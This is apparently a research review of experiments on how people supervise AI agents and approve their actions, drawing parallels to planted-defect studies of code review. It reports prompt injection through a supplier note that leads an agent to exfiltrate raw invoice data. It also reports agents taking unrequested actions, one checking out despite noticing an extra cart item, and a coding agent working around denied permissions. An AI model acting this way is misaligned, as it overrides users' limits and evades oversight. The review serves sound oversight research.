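A web agent with a sound plan can still go wrong because it visits pages that other people designed. Some contain dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they don't want, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people supervising an agent avoid these traps. Supervisors avoided more of them than people who did the tasks themselves, but much of the improvement came from the agent. In two later experiments, people deciding whether to allow individual actions approved between a quarter and two-thirds of those that the user had forbidden or never requested.

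### Sixteen websites with one trap each

Tang and colleagues built 16 websites in the style of popular shopping, social media and video sites, each with one task and one dark pattern. On one site, the task was to buy a single pack of paper towels, and the site quietly added another product to the cart. The researchers first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about dark patterns. For the supervised tasks, the researchers chose Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI launched in 2025, because it had done best in the unsupervised runs.

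Supervisors reviewed Operator's actions as they unfolded in a recording. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and the other showed the browser. Supervisors could pause the recording. Letting it run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

The percentages below are the shares of participants who avoided each trap. Each is based on about 10 to 12 people, so one person changes it by 8 to 10 points.

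| Trap | Person alone | Person supervising | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra screens before a membership can end | 100% | 100% | avoided |
| Adverts that look like search results | 70% | 92% | avoided |
| Extra product added to the cart | 70% | 100% | avoided |
| Expensive plan in large, bright type | 91% | 100% | avoided |
| Pre-ticked box for sharing data | 33% | 80% | asked the user |
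| Emotional wording in a product description | 83% | 100% | avoided |
| Checkbox with a confusing multiple negative | 45% | 82% | asked the user |
| Overcrowded settings menu | 100% | 100% | avoided |
| "300+ bought in past month" | 100% | 91% | avoided |
| Repeated pop-up asking for location | 83% | 100% | avoided |
| Subscription that requires data sharing | 25% | 50% | asked the user |
| "Only 2 items left in stock" | 91% | 100% | avoided |
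| Sign-up form that blocks commenting | 40% | 25% | asked the user |
| Data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20% | 33% | asked the user |
| Countdown timer on a product | 100% | 100% | avoided |
| Guilt-inducing label on the cancel button | 100% | 100% | avoided |

### Better than whom

Tang and colleagues write that participants supervising the agent were less likely to fall for dark patterns than people working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks. This slightly overstates the result, because supervisors did better in ten tasks, equally well in four and worse in two. In the four ties, everyone avoided the trap with or without the agent. Averaged over all 16 tasks, the avoidance rate was 72 per cent for people working alone and 85 per cent for supervisors.

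The agent's own results may help explain this gain. Operator by itself avoided 11 of the traps, and in the other five tasks it stopped and asked the user what to do. If the recordings matched those runs, supervisors had no mistake to catch in the 11 tasks, where all but two supervisors avoided the trap. In one failure the researchers noted, a supervisor disagreed with the agent's choice and then relied on a popularity label.

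In the five tasks where Operator asked and left the decision to the person, supervisors avoided the trap 53 per cent of the time (29 of 55 cases), compared with 33 per cent (18 of 55) for people working alone. A prompt from a cautious agent seems to have helped, but supervisors still went along with the trap in nearly half of the cases.

Some people who went along with the sign-up form may have been content to do so. The only way to avoid it was to give up on posting the comment, so someone who chose to create an account hasn't necessarily overlooked anything. The scoring can also count luck as resistance, because buying any paper plates without the popularity label counted as avoiding that trap, even if the buyer never read the label.

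Supervisors would have had much more to catch with the weaker agents from the first phase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers connected to a browser with extra software, each fell for six traps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate item in the cart and went to the checkout anyway. Tang and colleagues avoided such agents so that supervision wouldn't just correct an obviously weak one. That is reasonable for studying how supervision affects people, but it leaves open how often people catch an agent's mistakes.

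### Avoiding more and noticing less

After each task, participants said whether they had seen anything designed to push or trick them. They said no 66 per cent of the time when supervising and 59 per cent of the time when working alone. The difference is only about a dozen answers, but it goes in the opposite direction from the avoidance rates.

One reason is that supervisors often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them even when they hadn't identified the trap. Supervisors who do this may also stop an agent when nothing is wrong, but the study couldn't measure how often because every website in it had a trap.

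Supervisors also concentrated on the path the agent had taken. Four said they had looked only at the product it selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Some of what they overlooked was harmless, such as a misleading label on a product nobody buys, but they also lost the chance to find a better option. A written plan could narrow attention in the same way, because it usually describes only one approach.

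Eight participants also said they switched between the text and the browser on the split screen and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly, although they could have paused the recording. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had done something. Approving a plan in advance would remove the time pressure, but users would still have to guess the agent's reasons unless the plan explained them.

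### Approving actions nobody requested

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, planted unrequested actions among ordinary ones and asked people to allow or deny each action. Every request described a single action before it happened, so it resembled a one-step plan.

The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each request described the action in plain, neutral words, without a warning, next to "Allow" and "Deny" buttons.

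In the group that decided on every action, 34 people approved 40 per cent of the unrequested actions and 94 per cent of the required ones. Counting a denial as an objection gives an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.06, so d′ is about 1.8 and the bias c is about 0.66. These people were reluctant to object, but they distinguished the two kinds of action far better than He and colleagues' participants distinguished sound errand plans from faulty ones, for which d′ was about zero. The comparison is rough, because this study measured decisions and He and colleagues measured trust. The difference may arise partly because people can recognise that nobody requested a lounge pass without knowing anything about the agent's tools.

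But they may not have been comparing each action with the request. Approval was 88 per cent for calling the airport to confirm the flight, 21 per cent for a public post about the trip, and between 32 and 35 per cent for each of the other five. Nobody had asked for the airport call either, but it sounds harmless and costs nothing. People seem to have judged the actions largely by how much harm they could do. That is often sensible, and many users would welcome the call, but people who judge this way would probably also approve a harmful unrequested action if it sounded harmless.

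For Yan's second group of 44 people, a model screened the actions first. It let eight through and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Yan had told this group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which was itself a mild warning. They still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who saw all 18 requests.

The remaining 35 participants first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They could allow such actions, forbid them or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time.

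That figure leaves out people who had forbidden a category, since they never saw those requests. If the count includes actions that the rules automatically allowed or blocked, 60 per cent of unrequested actions still went ahead, about 20 points more than in the group that decided on every action. Some later recruits went only into the group with rules, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was 25 points in the original random sample.

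Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risks. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that people who had answered questions about their preferences accepted more flawed answers. Participants with rules received 56 requests to approve something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but these approvals are harder to explain by participants simply wanting extras such as lounge passes.

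### Requests whose danger lies in earlier steps

An agent's request can look harmless even to a user who remembers exactly what she asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

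The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers decide on 12 requests each, six of them unsafe. Each of the four displays had its own group of 20 people:

- The short prompt gave a brief description of the action.
- The exact prompt added the details of the action.
- The log also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order of time.
- The consequence display contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect above the buttons, for example that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows".

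None of the displays notified reviewers that a request broke the rules. The last two columns below count each refusal as an objection and pool everyone's answers.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55% | 8% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact prompt | 43% | 10% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 33% | 13% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
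| Consequence display | 24% | 14% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Better information improved people's ability to tell unsafe requests from sound ones, but it also made them more willing to refuse, and the second effect was larger. If d′ had stayed at 1.26 and only the bias towards approving had fallen to 0.19, people would have refused about 67 per cent of the unsafe requests, compared with 45 per cent for the short prompt and 76 per cent for the consequence display. Refusing a sound request did little harm in this experiment, and a user guarding confidential invoices might accept a few more such refusals.

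We can't infer much about carelessness from the 55 per cent figure, because the short prompt showed neither the user's restriction nor the file's history. Oddly, people with this prompt still refused unsafe requests more than five times as often as sound ones. Either the descriptions contained clues to the danger, or participants knew more about each task than the prompt showed.

It is also uncertain whether the consequence display works better than the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, it reduced unsafe approvals by 8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

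The statements about consequences were correct in the experiment, but in a product a program would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately, without reviewers. Of the 120 points where the next action would break a rule, it raised an alert at 107, wrongly judged the action acceptable at seven, and reported missing evidence at six. A reviewer who reads a reassuring statement at one of those seven points may be worse off than one who has to work through the log. The researchers recommend testing this by showing people deliberately wrong statements, which would be a planted-flaw experiment on the display.

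Their example also shows a limit of plan review. The plan could be sound, as with the museum tickets bought for the wrong day, because the agent departs from it only after reading the supplier's note. Only a check during the work, or a program that blocks the transfer, could stop the agent from sending the file.

Participants in both permission experiments knew that their job was to approve or refuse. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes HAT-Lab, a platform that gives people realistic tasks with an agent without preparing them for a security test. Hossain and colleagues summarise the result as people rarely noticing when a compromised agent deceives them, but don't give a rate. This fits the idea that an explicit question makes people more alert, but the two kinds of study differ in too many ways to measure the effect.

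### What practitioners do with permission requests

Programmers who use agents often answer such requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

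One interviewee found careful reading exhausting. Another said that checking everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Practitioners look for signs of risk instead of reading every request closely. Most said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges (77 per cent) or is unexpected (64 per cent). Two-thirds are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task.

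These are sensible habits, and they would probably catch the purchase of a lounge pass. They would help less with the invoice file, because sending it is expected and fits the task. People may also not act as they say they would. In the survey, 59 per cent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, while about a third of the people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment let the assistant read private messages. The survey and the experiment involved different people, and the messages were imaginary, so the comparison is only suggestive.

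Denying a request doesn't always resolve the supervisor's concern either. One interviewee denied several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. An experiment that records only whether people press "Deny" would count those refusals as successes.

### Why an approval rate is not a miss rate

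Salerno and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Anthropic, *How We Built Claude Code Auto Mode*, for the figure that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. It is tempting to read this as evidence that people wave through nearly everything, including dangerous actions. But the approval rate depends mostly on how many requests are sound. If π is the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, then

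approval rate = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − H)

where 1 − H is the miss rate. Suppose that 2 per cent of requests ought to be refused, an invented figure, and that users behave like the people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action. They approve 94.1 per cent of sound requests and miss 40.3 per cent of the others, so the approval rate is 0.98 × 0.941 + 0.02 × 0.403, or 93 per cent.

The approval rate would be 92.2 per cent if the same users caught every bad request and 94.2 per cent if they caught none. A small change in how often people refuse sound requests could completely hide that difference of two percentage points. To estimate the miss rate, Anthropic would have to establish which requests users should have refused, for instance by having experts judge a sample of approved ones.

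## Planted defects in reviews of code and requirements

Calculating a miss rate from a log of approvals requires knowing how many of the requests were bad. Software testers had a similar problem, since they could count the bugs they had found but not the ones still in the program. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM suggested adding known bugs and seeing how many the testers caught. Other researchers have since planted defects to measure the people who review software rather than the software. Their clearest result is that reviewers find far more defects when told what kind to look for. The participants reviewed code or requirements documents written by people, so the evidence is indirect for how well people review agents' plans.

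### Estimating the defects nobody has found

According to *Software Quality*, a 1998 article in Dr. Dobb's Journal, Mills developed error seeding (also called fault seeding) to estimate how many faults a program contains. A team that knows roughly how many are left can decide whether to go on testing. An engineer plants *S* defects in a program that also has an unknown number *N* of natural ones. Testers who can't tell the two kinds apart then find *s* planted defects and *n* natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers should have found about the same share of each, so s/S ≈ n/N. The estimated number of natural defects is therefore

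N̂ = nS / s

If the engineer plants 20 defects and the testers find 12 of them along with 30 natural ones, they have caught 60 per cent of the planted defects and presumably about 60 per cent of the natural ones. The formula gives a total of 30 × 20 / 12 = 50 natural defects, which leaves 20 still hidden.

That estimate is rough even if the assumption holds, since the testers may by chance have found an unusually high or low share of the planted defects. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. In the example, an exact 95 per cent interval runs from 35 to 90 natural defects, so 5 to 60 could still be hidden.

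The assumption itself causes more trouble, because planting more defects doesn't make it true. If testers find a share *a* of the planted defects and a share *b* of the natural ones, the formula gives about N × b/a instead of N. If the planted defects in the example were unusually well hidden, and the testers really found 75 per cent of the natural ones, the program had only 40 natural defects, and 10 remain. If they found only 40 per cent, it had 75, and 45 remain.

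Planted defects may well be harder to find than real ones. In 2005 Andrews and two co-authors compared the two in programs with known faults and large pools of test cases. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while small automatic changes to the code behaved much like real faults. But the researchers measured whether tests exposed a fault, and the results may differ for human readers. In the plan experiments, Ghosh and colleagues' detection rates predict how well people would catch an agent's own flaws only if those flaws are about as hard to see as the planted ones.

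Researchers can estimate the number of hidden defects without planting any by comparing what several reviewers find. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) evaluated models for this that biologists first used to estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many turned up both times. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws and another finds eight, and five are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws. If her eight are also half of all the flaws, there are 16, and the two reviewers have missed three. The estimate is too low when some flaws are obvious and others obscure, because both reviewers find the obvious ones and their lists overlap more. Briand and colleagues pointed out that few studies had checked such predictions against the true number of remaining defects.

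A user normally reviews her agent's plan alone, so this method wouldn't help her. It could help experimenters, whose answer keys leave out accidental errors such as the unsupported claims in Ghosh and colleagues' draft about the council meeting. If many participants independently report an error that isn't in the key, the overlap between their comments gives a rough estimate of how many others there are.

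### Requirements documents

A requirements specification is written before a program and describes what the program must do, so reviewing one is the closest older parallel to reviewing a plan. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, compared three ways of reading these specifications, using 48 graduate students in computer science in 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control.

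The researchers planted none of the 42 faults they counted in the water-level document or the 26 in the cruise-control document. The faults came from the original writers or were introduced by accident when the researchers adapted the text. Like the flaws in He and colleagues' errand plans, they occurred naturally, so the detection rates depend on how complete the researchers' list was.

Porter, Votta and Basili sorted the faults into omissions and errors of commission. Omissions were missing functions, performance requirements, interfaces or descriptions of the program's environment. Errors of commission were ambiguous or inconsistent information, incorrect or unnecessary functions, and material in the wrong section. The missing, wrong and unnecessary steps in Ghosh and colleagues' plans would all fit this scheme.

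Some students read ad hoc, looking for any kind of fault without a set procedure. Others used a checklist. In the scenario method, each team member followed a procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for data used inconsistently, one for incorrect functions, and one for ambiguous or missing functions. Team members read alone, then met to pool their findings.

Scenario readers had the highest detection rate, about 35 per cent higher than that of readers using the other two methods. They did better on the faults their own procedure targeted and no worse on the rest. Students with a checklist did no better than students without one. The meetings didn't help either. Teams found a few new faults in them, but their reports omitted about as many that a member had already found alone.

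In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers, and almost all of the statistical tests had the same outcome. This makes it less likely that the scenario method only compensates for students' inexperience.

Part of the gain may come from dividing the work among three people. A user reviewing her own plan can't do that, but she could make separate passes. For the train booking, one pass would check that every item in the request has a step, and another would look for steps that spend money or share data. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since questions about the assumptions in a particular step seemed to work better than the same general questions for every task.

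The student inspectors had practised on a third specification before the experiment, and few people practise reading plans. But a user wrote the request, so she has the advantage of knowing what the plan should contain. An inspector reading about a cruise-control system has to use the document and a general idea of how cars behave to work out what is missing.

### Reading code and running it

A user can't run a plan before approving it, but early experiments on code suggest that careful reading can make up for some of this disadvantage. In *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987), 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in four small programs. Some of the faults were the original programmers' own, and others were planted.

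The participants used three techniques. In code reading by stepwise abstraction, the reader describes what each small piece of code does, combines the descriptions into one of the whole program, and compares that with the specification. In functional testing, the tester chooses inputs from the specification without studying the code. In structural testing, the tester chooses inputs until every statement in the program has run at least once.

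The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and more faults per hour. In one group of students, reading and functional testing found equally many faults and both beat structural testing, while in another group the three techniques did not differ. A report from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, *A comparison of software verification techniques*, describes an experiment with a similar outcome, in which code reading found the most errors at the lowest cost and structural testing was the least effective. The popular claim that reading finds 80 per cent more faults per hour than testing, repeated in IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing*, rests on Basili and Selby's experiment and a 1989 paper on inspections. The students in Basili and Selby's experiment found no more faults per hour by reading than by testing.

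Code readers were also the best at estimating what share of the faults they had found. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment mostly relied on quick tests, and they were highly confident in the work they submitted, though it had hidden defects. Stepwise abstraction requires readers to say what each piece of code does, so they probably notice what they don't understand. Someone reviewing a plan could similarly restate what each step will accomplish and compare that with the request, but this takes effort, and approving a plan is supposed to be quick.

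### Telling reviewers what to look for

Modern code review is less formal: a programmer reads a colleague's changes on a screen, usually alone, and leaves comments. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) planted security flaws in about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays and had 146 participants review it. The participants knew only that the study was about improving code review. Most were developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

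Each participant saw one of two flaws, both caused by accepting outside input without checking it. In the SQL injection version, the program pastes the input straight into a database command, so an attacker can type text that the database treats as part of the command. Many programmers know this flaw by name. In the other version, the program accepts a quantity without checking its limits, so someone can gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number.

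Fifty-two of 80 participants (65 per cent) found the SQL injection, and 14 of 66 (21 per cent) found the unchecked quantity. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions to check that people were taking the task seriously, and 76 of the 146 found it. Finding the bug had no detectable relation to finding the security flaw, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. It seems that people recognised the SQL injection because they had seen the pattern before, and that the unchecked quantity was unfamiliar.

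The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. After the warning, 60 of the 146 participants had still not found the flaw in their code.

No group looked again without a warning, so a second reading alone might account for some of these finds. That seems unlikely, because nobody who looked again reported the ordinary bug for the first time. The warning apparently led people to look for security problems but not to read more carefully in general. It also misled some of them, as eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

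In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) compared giving reviewers the instruction from the start with giving them no instruction. They recruited 150 people, 71 per cent of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java that register new users of a website. When a database error occurs, the code writes the user's email address and unprotected password to a log file. It also scrambles stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

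One group received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these groups also had a checklist, one with 22 questions and the other with only the seven that applied to the code. Both lists included the questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
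|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

According to the paper's summary, the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the share found rose from 12 per cent (8 of 66) to 54 per cent (44 of 82) with the instruction alone, an increase of about four and a half times. The instruction was only a few sentences long, and its effect is still the largest of any intervention in these code-review experiments.

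Some participants who weren't given the instruction said they had concentrated on the structure and readability of the code, and three said that finding this kind of problem wasn't their responsibility. Someone who approves an agent's plan may likewise check whether it seems sensible, but not whether it leaves something out or shares a card number.

The checklists made no detectable difference beyond the instruction, though the groups were too small to exclude a modest benefit. For the weak scrambling, the seven-item list did 7 percentage points better than the instruction alone, with a 95 per cent interval from about 14 points worse to 28 points better. But this list was close to ideal, because people who knew where the flaws were had fitted it to the code, and a real one would be worse. Some participants read the list only after their review. Others read the relevant question but lacked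 the knowledge to answer it, such as one who had judged MD5 a good choice.

This agrees with the result for requirements documents but not with every study of checklists. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a checklist helped undergraduates find more issues and halved their false alarms. Checklists may help beginners more than experienced reviewers, and most users who approve plans are beginners at reviewing.

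Neither of the two vulnerability experiments included a sound version of the code, so they give no false alarm rates. The researchers counted a flaw as found only if the participant had identified it, so random objections can't explain the gain. The instruction may still have made people more willing to mention doubts, including doubts about sound code.

A colleague's comment can also act as a reminder. In 2020 Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers review code in which an earlier reviewer had apparently already pointed out a bug. The researchers expected the comment to make developers look for similar bugs and overlook others. According to the summary in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), it did not make them worse at finding other types of bug, and it helped when it concerned a type they don't normally look for. The clarifying questions in Zheng and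 colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect, but they were about the user's preferences and did not suggest that anything might be wrong.

### File order and the size of the change

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's position affects the defects reviewers find in it. Their 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed five new Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each had one planted defect, and half of the participants saw these two files swapped. No participant knew beforehand that the files contained defects.

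One defect was in the discount code of an online shop. According to the comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10 per cent off, but the code gives the discount only to levels 3 and 4. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61 per cent) noticed the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36 per cent) when it came last. Reviewers needed no special knowledge to find the error, since they only had to compare the comment with a line of code just below it, but two in five missed it even when the file came first.

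The other defect was a missing "break" in the shipping charges. After applying the rate for the United Kingdom, the program carries on into the default case and doubles the charge. When the file with this defect came first, 26 of 50 people (52 per cent) found it, compared with 24 of 56 (43 per cent) when the file came last. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 10 points in favour of the last position to 28 points in favour of the first. The experiment shows that position mattered for the discount defect, but leaves open whether it mattered for this one.

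Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters said afterwards that the position of a defect had not influenced them. Fregnan and colleagues also found that files further down the list received fewer comments in 219,476 sets of proposed changes to open-source projects, even after allowing for the size of each change.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) also tried different orders within a change. Fifty people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small and two larger changes to an open-source program in which the researchers had planted extra defects. Reviewers were clearly more effective on the small change, but the results didn't settle whether the order mattered. Reviewers with more working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, were somewhat better at finding defects that required combining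 information from distant parts of the code, but hardly better at finding others.

A plan can also have spread-out flaws like these, where a step is fine by itself but wrong because of something in the request or an earlier step. One example is the approval to send a file of invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The reader has little to remember when a short plan and the request fit on one screen, but much more when checking an action record with dozens of entries.

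Project histories offer a larger sample, but researchers can't be sure what the reviewers should have found. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 sets of proposed changes from 182 projects. The share of files later involved in a bug fix rose from 56.7 per cent for files in first position to 61.5 per cent for files in thirtieth. This share was lowest for changes of around ten files and higher for very small and very large ones. Each extra file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7 per cent.

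These differences are small, and they needn't come from reviewers' attention. Alphabetical order puts different kinds of file at the top and bottom, and some kinds attract more bugs. The outcome measure is also loose, because more than half of all the files counted as involved in a later fix. So the figures are consistent with the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues but add little to it. Rahman, Codabux and Roy also slightly misreport that experiment as showing that people were 64 per cent more likely to find bugs in the first file. The 64 per cent is the reduction in the odds of finding the discount defect when its file came last. From the counts, people were about 69 per cent more likely to find that defect when its file came first than when it came last, and the estimate applies only to that defect, not to bugs in general.

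### Where the comparison with plans breaks down

Code review is usually one of several safeguards. If a reviewer misses the wrong discount, a test may still expose it, and a programmer can change the line later. An approved plan to pay someone has fewer safeguards after it. The participants who reviewed the code for vulnerabilities were told to assume that it worked and passed its tests, so they had to rely on reading it. In this respect, their task was closer to plan review than the one given to Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, who could run everything.

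Code reviewers are also trained to read code. Most participants in the modern experiments had years of practice, and without a hint they found between 3 and 65 per cent of the planted flaws, depending on the flaw. Untrained users won't necessarily do worse on plans, because reading a list of six steps in English takes far less skill than reading Java, and the user often already has the knowledge needed, such as when she wants to come home.

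Omissions are probably harder to catch in plans than in code. When a programmer forgets to check a quantity, the code still has a line that receives it, where a reader can ask what happens if it is negative. Documentation often helps too, as the comment about membership levels did. Nothing in the train plan points to the missing step of sending the tickets to the manager. The user could find the omission by comparing the plan with the request, which would take half a minute. The experiments on vulnerabilities suggest that many people won't make a check like this unprompted, but that a plain instruction may be enough. Nobody appears to have tried such an instruction on agents' plans.

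## Which kinds of flaw go unseen

Code reviewers found far more flaws when the researchers told them what to look for. A reviewer can see some flaws in a plan just by reading it, but to see others she needs the request, a fact from somewhere else, or an idea of what an action will do. The experiments suggest that people miss a flaw most easily when nothing in front of them prompts the right check. But we can't use them to rank the kinds of flaw, because neither plan experiment tried different kinds in the same plan.

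### Seven kinds of flaw

The examples below all come from variants of the invented train booking, in which the user wants to travel from Leeds to London on Tuesday, return that evening, spend at most £120 in total, and have the tickets sent to her manager.

| Kind of flaw | Example | What the reviewer needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the plan | Step 2 pays for the tickets and step 3 compares prices | The plan |
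| Conflict with the request | The agent searches for a return on Wednesday | The plan and the request |
| Missing requirement | No step sends the tickets to the manager | The request, checked item by item |
| Wrong detail | The tickets go to an address the manager no longer uses | The right address |
| Unstated assumption | The agent picks a ticket valid on one train only, which works if the meeting ends on time | Knowledge of her own day, and the thought that it could run late |
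| Unnecessary step | The agent looks up London hotels | The purpose of the trip |
| Unsafe side effect | The agent stores the card number in a shared folder | Who can open the folder |

Some flaws fit two rows. A wrong date conflicts with the request if the user gave the date, but is a wrong detail if the user has to look it up in a diary. The planted step in the app-review task, which emphasised praise, conflicts with the reviews. It also fits poorly with step 2 of the plan, which collects "issues or praise points", so a careful reader might have become suspicious before opening any reviews. The two unnecessary steps in the Anne Frank plan instead make each other look necessary, because one sorts the article into themes and the other summarises "all the themes".

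The faults in the three errand plans were all unstated assumptions about the agent's tools, and the card plan also lacked a step.

Comparing the plan with the request can also miss a flaw in the request itself. In the flight task of He and colleagues, the user has an important meeting "next Wednesday" but asks to fly out tomorrow and return tomorrow night. The dates don't fit unless tomorrow is that Wednesday. The plan followed the request and got the top grade, so the study counted participants who distrusted it as wrong, even if their doubts were about the meeting date.

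### What the experiments found for each kind

| Kind of flaw | Experiment and material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Fregnan and colleagues, code: a discount that contradicts the comment above it | 61% found it in the first file, 36% in the last |
| Conflict with the request | He and colleagues, execution of the trip plan: an itinerary that doesn't match | 19 to 23 of 59 people distrusted the wrong result |
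| Conflict with the request | Kaufman and colleagues, one-line statements of what code should do | 49% of wrong statements rejected |
| Wrong, missing and unnecessary steps | Ghosh and colleagues, plan and draft together | Less accurate than on sound plans; no comparison of kinds |
| Missing requirement | The Accenture field experiment, AI-written text | 17% of omissions found without highlighting |
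| Missing requirement | Dissanayake and colleagues, code that ignores refunds | 9 of 12 programmers fixed it |
| Wrong detail, mixed with other errors | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, action records | 13 of 24 wrong answers recognised |
| Unstated assumption | He and colleagues, plans | 3 to 21% distrusted each faulty plan |
| Unnecessary step, some also unsafe | Yan, requests for single actions | 40% approved when people decided on every action |
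| Unsafe side effect | Hossain and colleagues, requests for single actions | 24 to 55% approved, depending on the display |
| Unsafe side effect | Braz and colleagues, code that logs a password | 3% found it unprompted, 46% when asked to look for security problems |

The trip figure is a range because the paper reports how many people's trust matched the result, without separating right results from wrong ones. The participants in that row did not edit the plan or supervise the agent.

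The figures in the last column don't show that assumptions about tools are the hardest flaws to see or that ignored refunds are the easiest. Some count distrust, some count refusals, and others count only people who named or repaired the flaw. The reviewers also ranged from online volunteers to professional programmers, and most of them weren't reading plans.

Only the writing experiment put several kinds of flaw in plans and used the same measure for all of them, but Ghosh and colleagues decline to compare the kinds because each appeared in only one task. They say they tried to balance how hard the errors seemed, but could not fully control the effect of error type. Their caution is justified, because accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks, including the two with sound plans, where flaws can't explain the difference. One of those two was a very short warm-up, but the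 other tasks also varied in length and subject.

The forcing questions may also have differed in quality. Step 2 of the Anne Frank plan is one of the two unnecessary steps, but in the paper's appendix its assumptions question quotes the wording of step 1. If participants saw the same text, anyone who opened that question was asked about a sound step instead of the unnecessary one.

Researchers could separate the effect of the kind of flaw from the effect of the task by writing three versions of each plan, one with a wrong step, one with a missing step and one with an unnecessary step. Each participant would review three tasks with a different kind of flaw in each, and the researchers would rotate which flaw went with which task between participants. If people missed one kind of flaw in all three tasks, the difficulty would come from the flaw rather than the task.

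### Why omissions should be harder to see

A reader can question a wrong step when she reaches it in the plan. Since a missing step doesn't appear in the plan, she notices it only if she thinks to go back to the request.

A missing item is even harder to notice if the request doesn't mention it. The council request specified action items, but the credit-card errand doesn't mention looking up the full card number, so checking the plan against the request would not reveal that gap.

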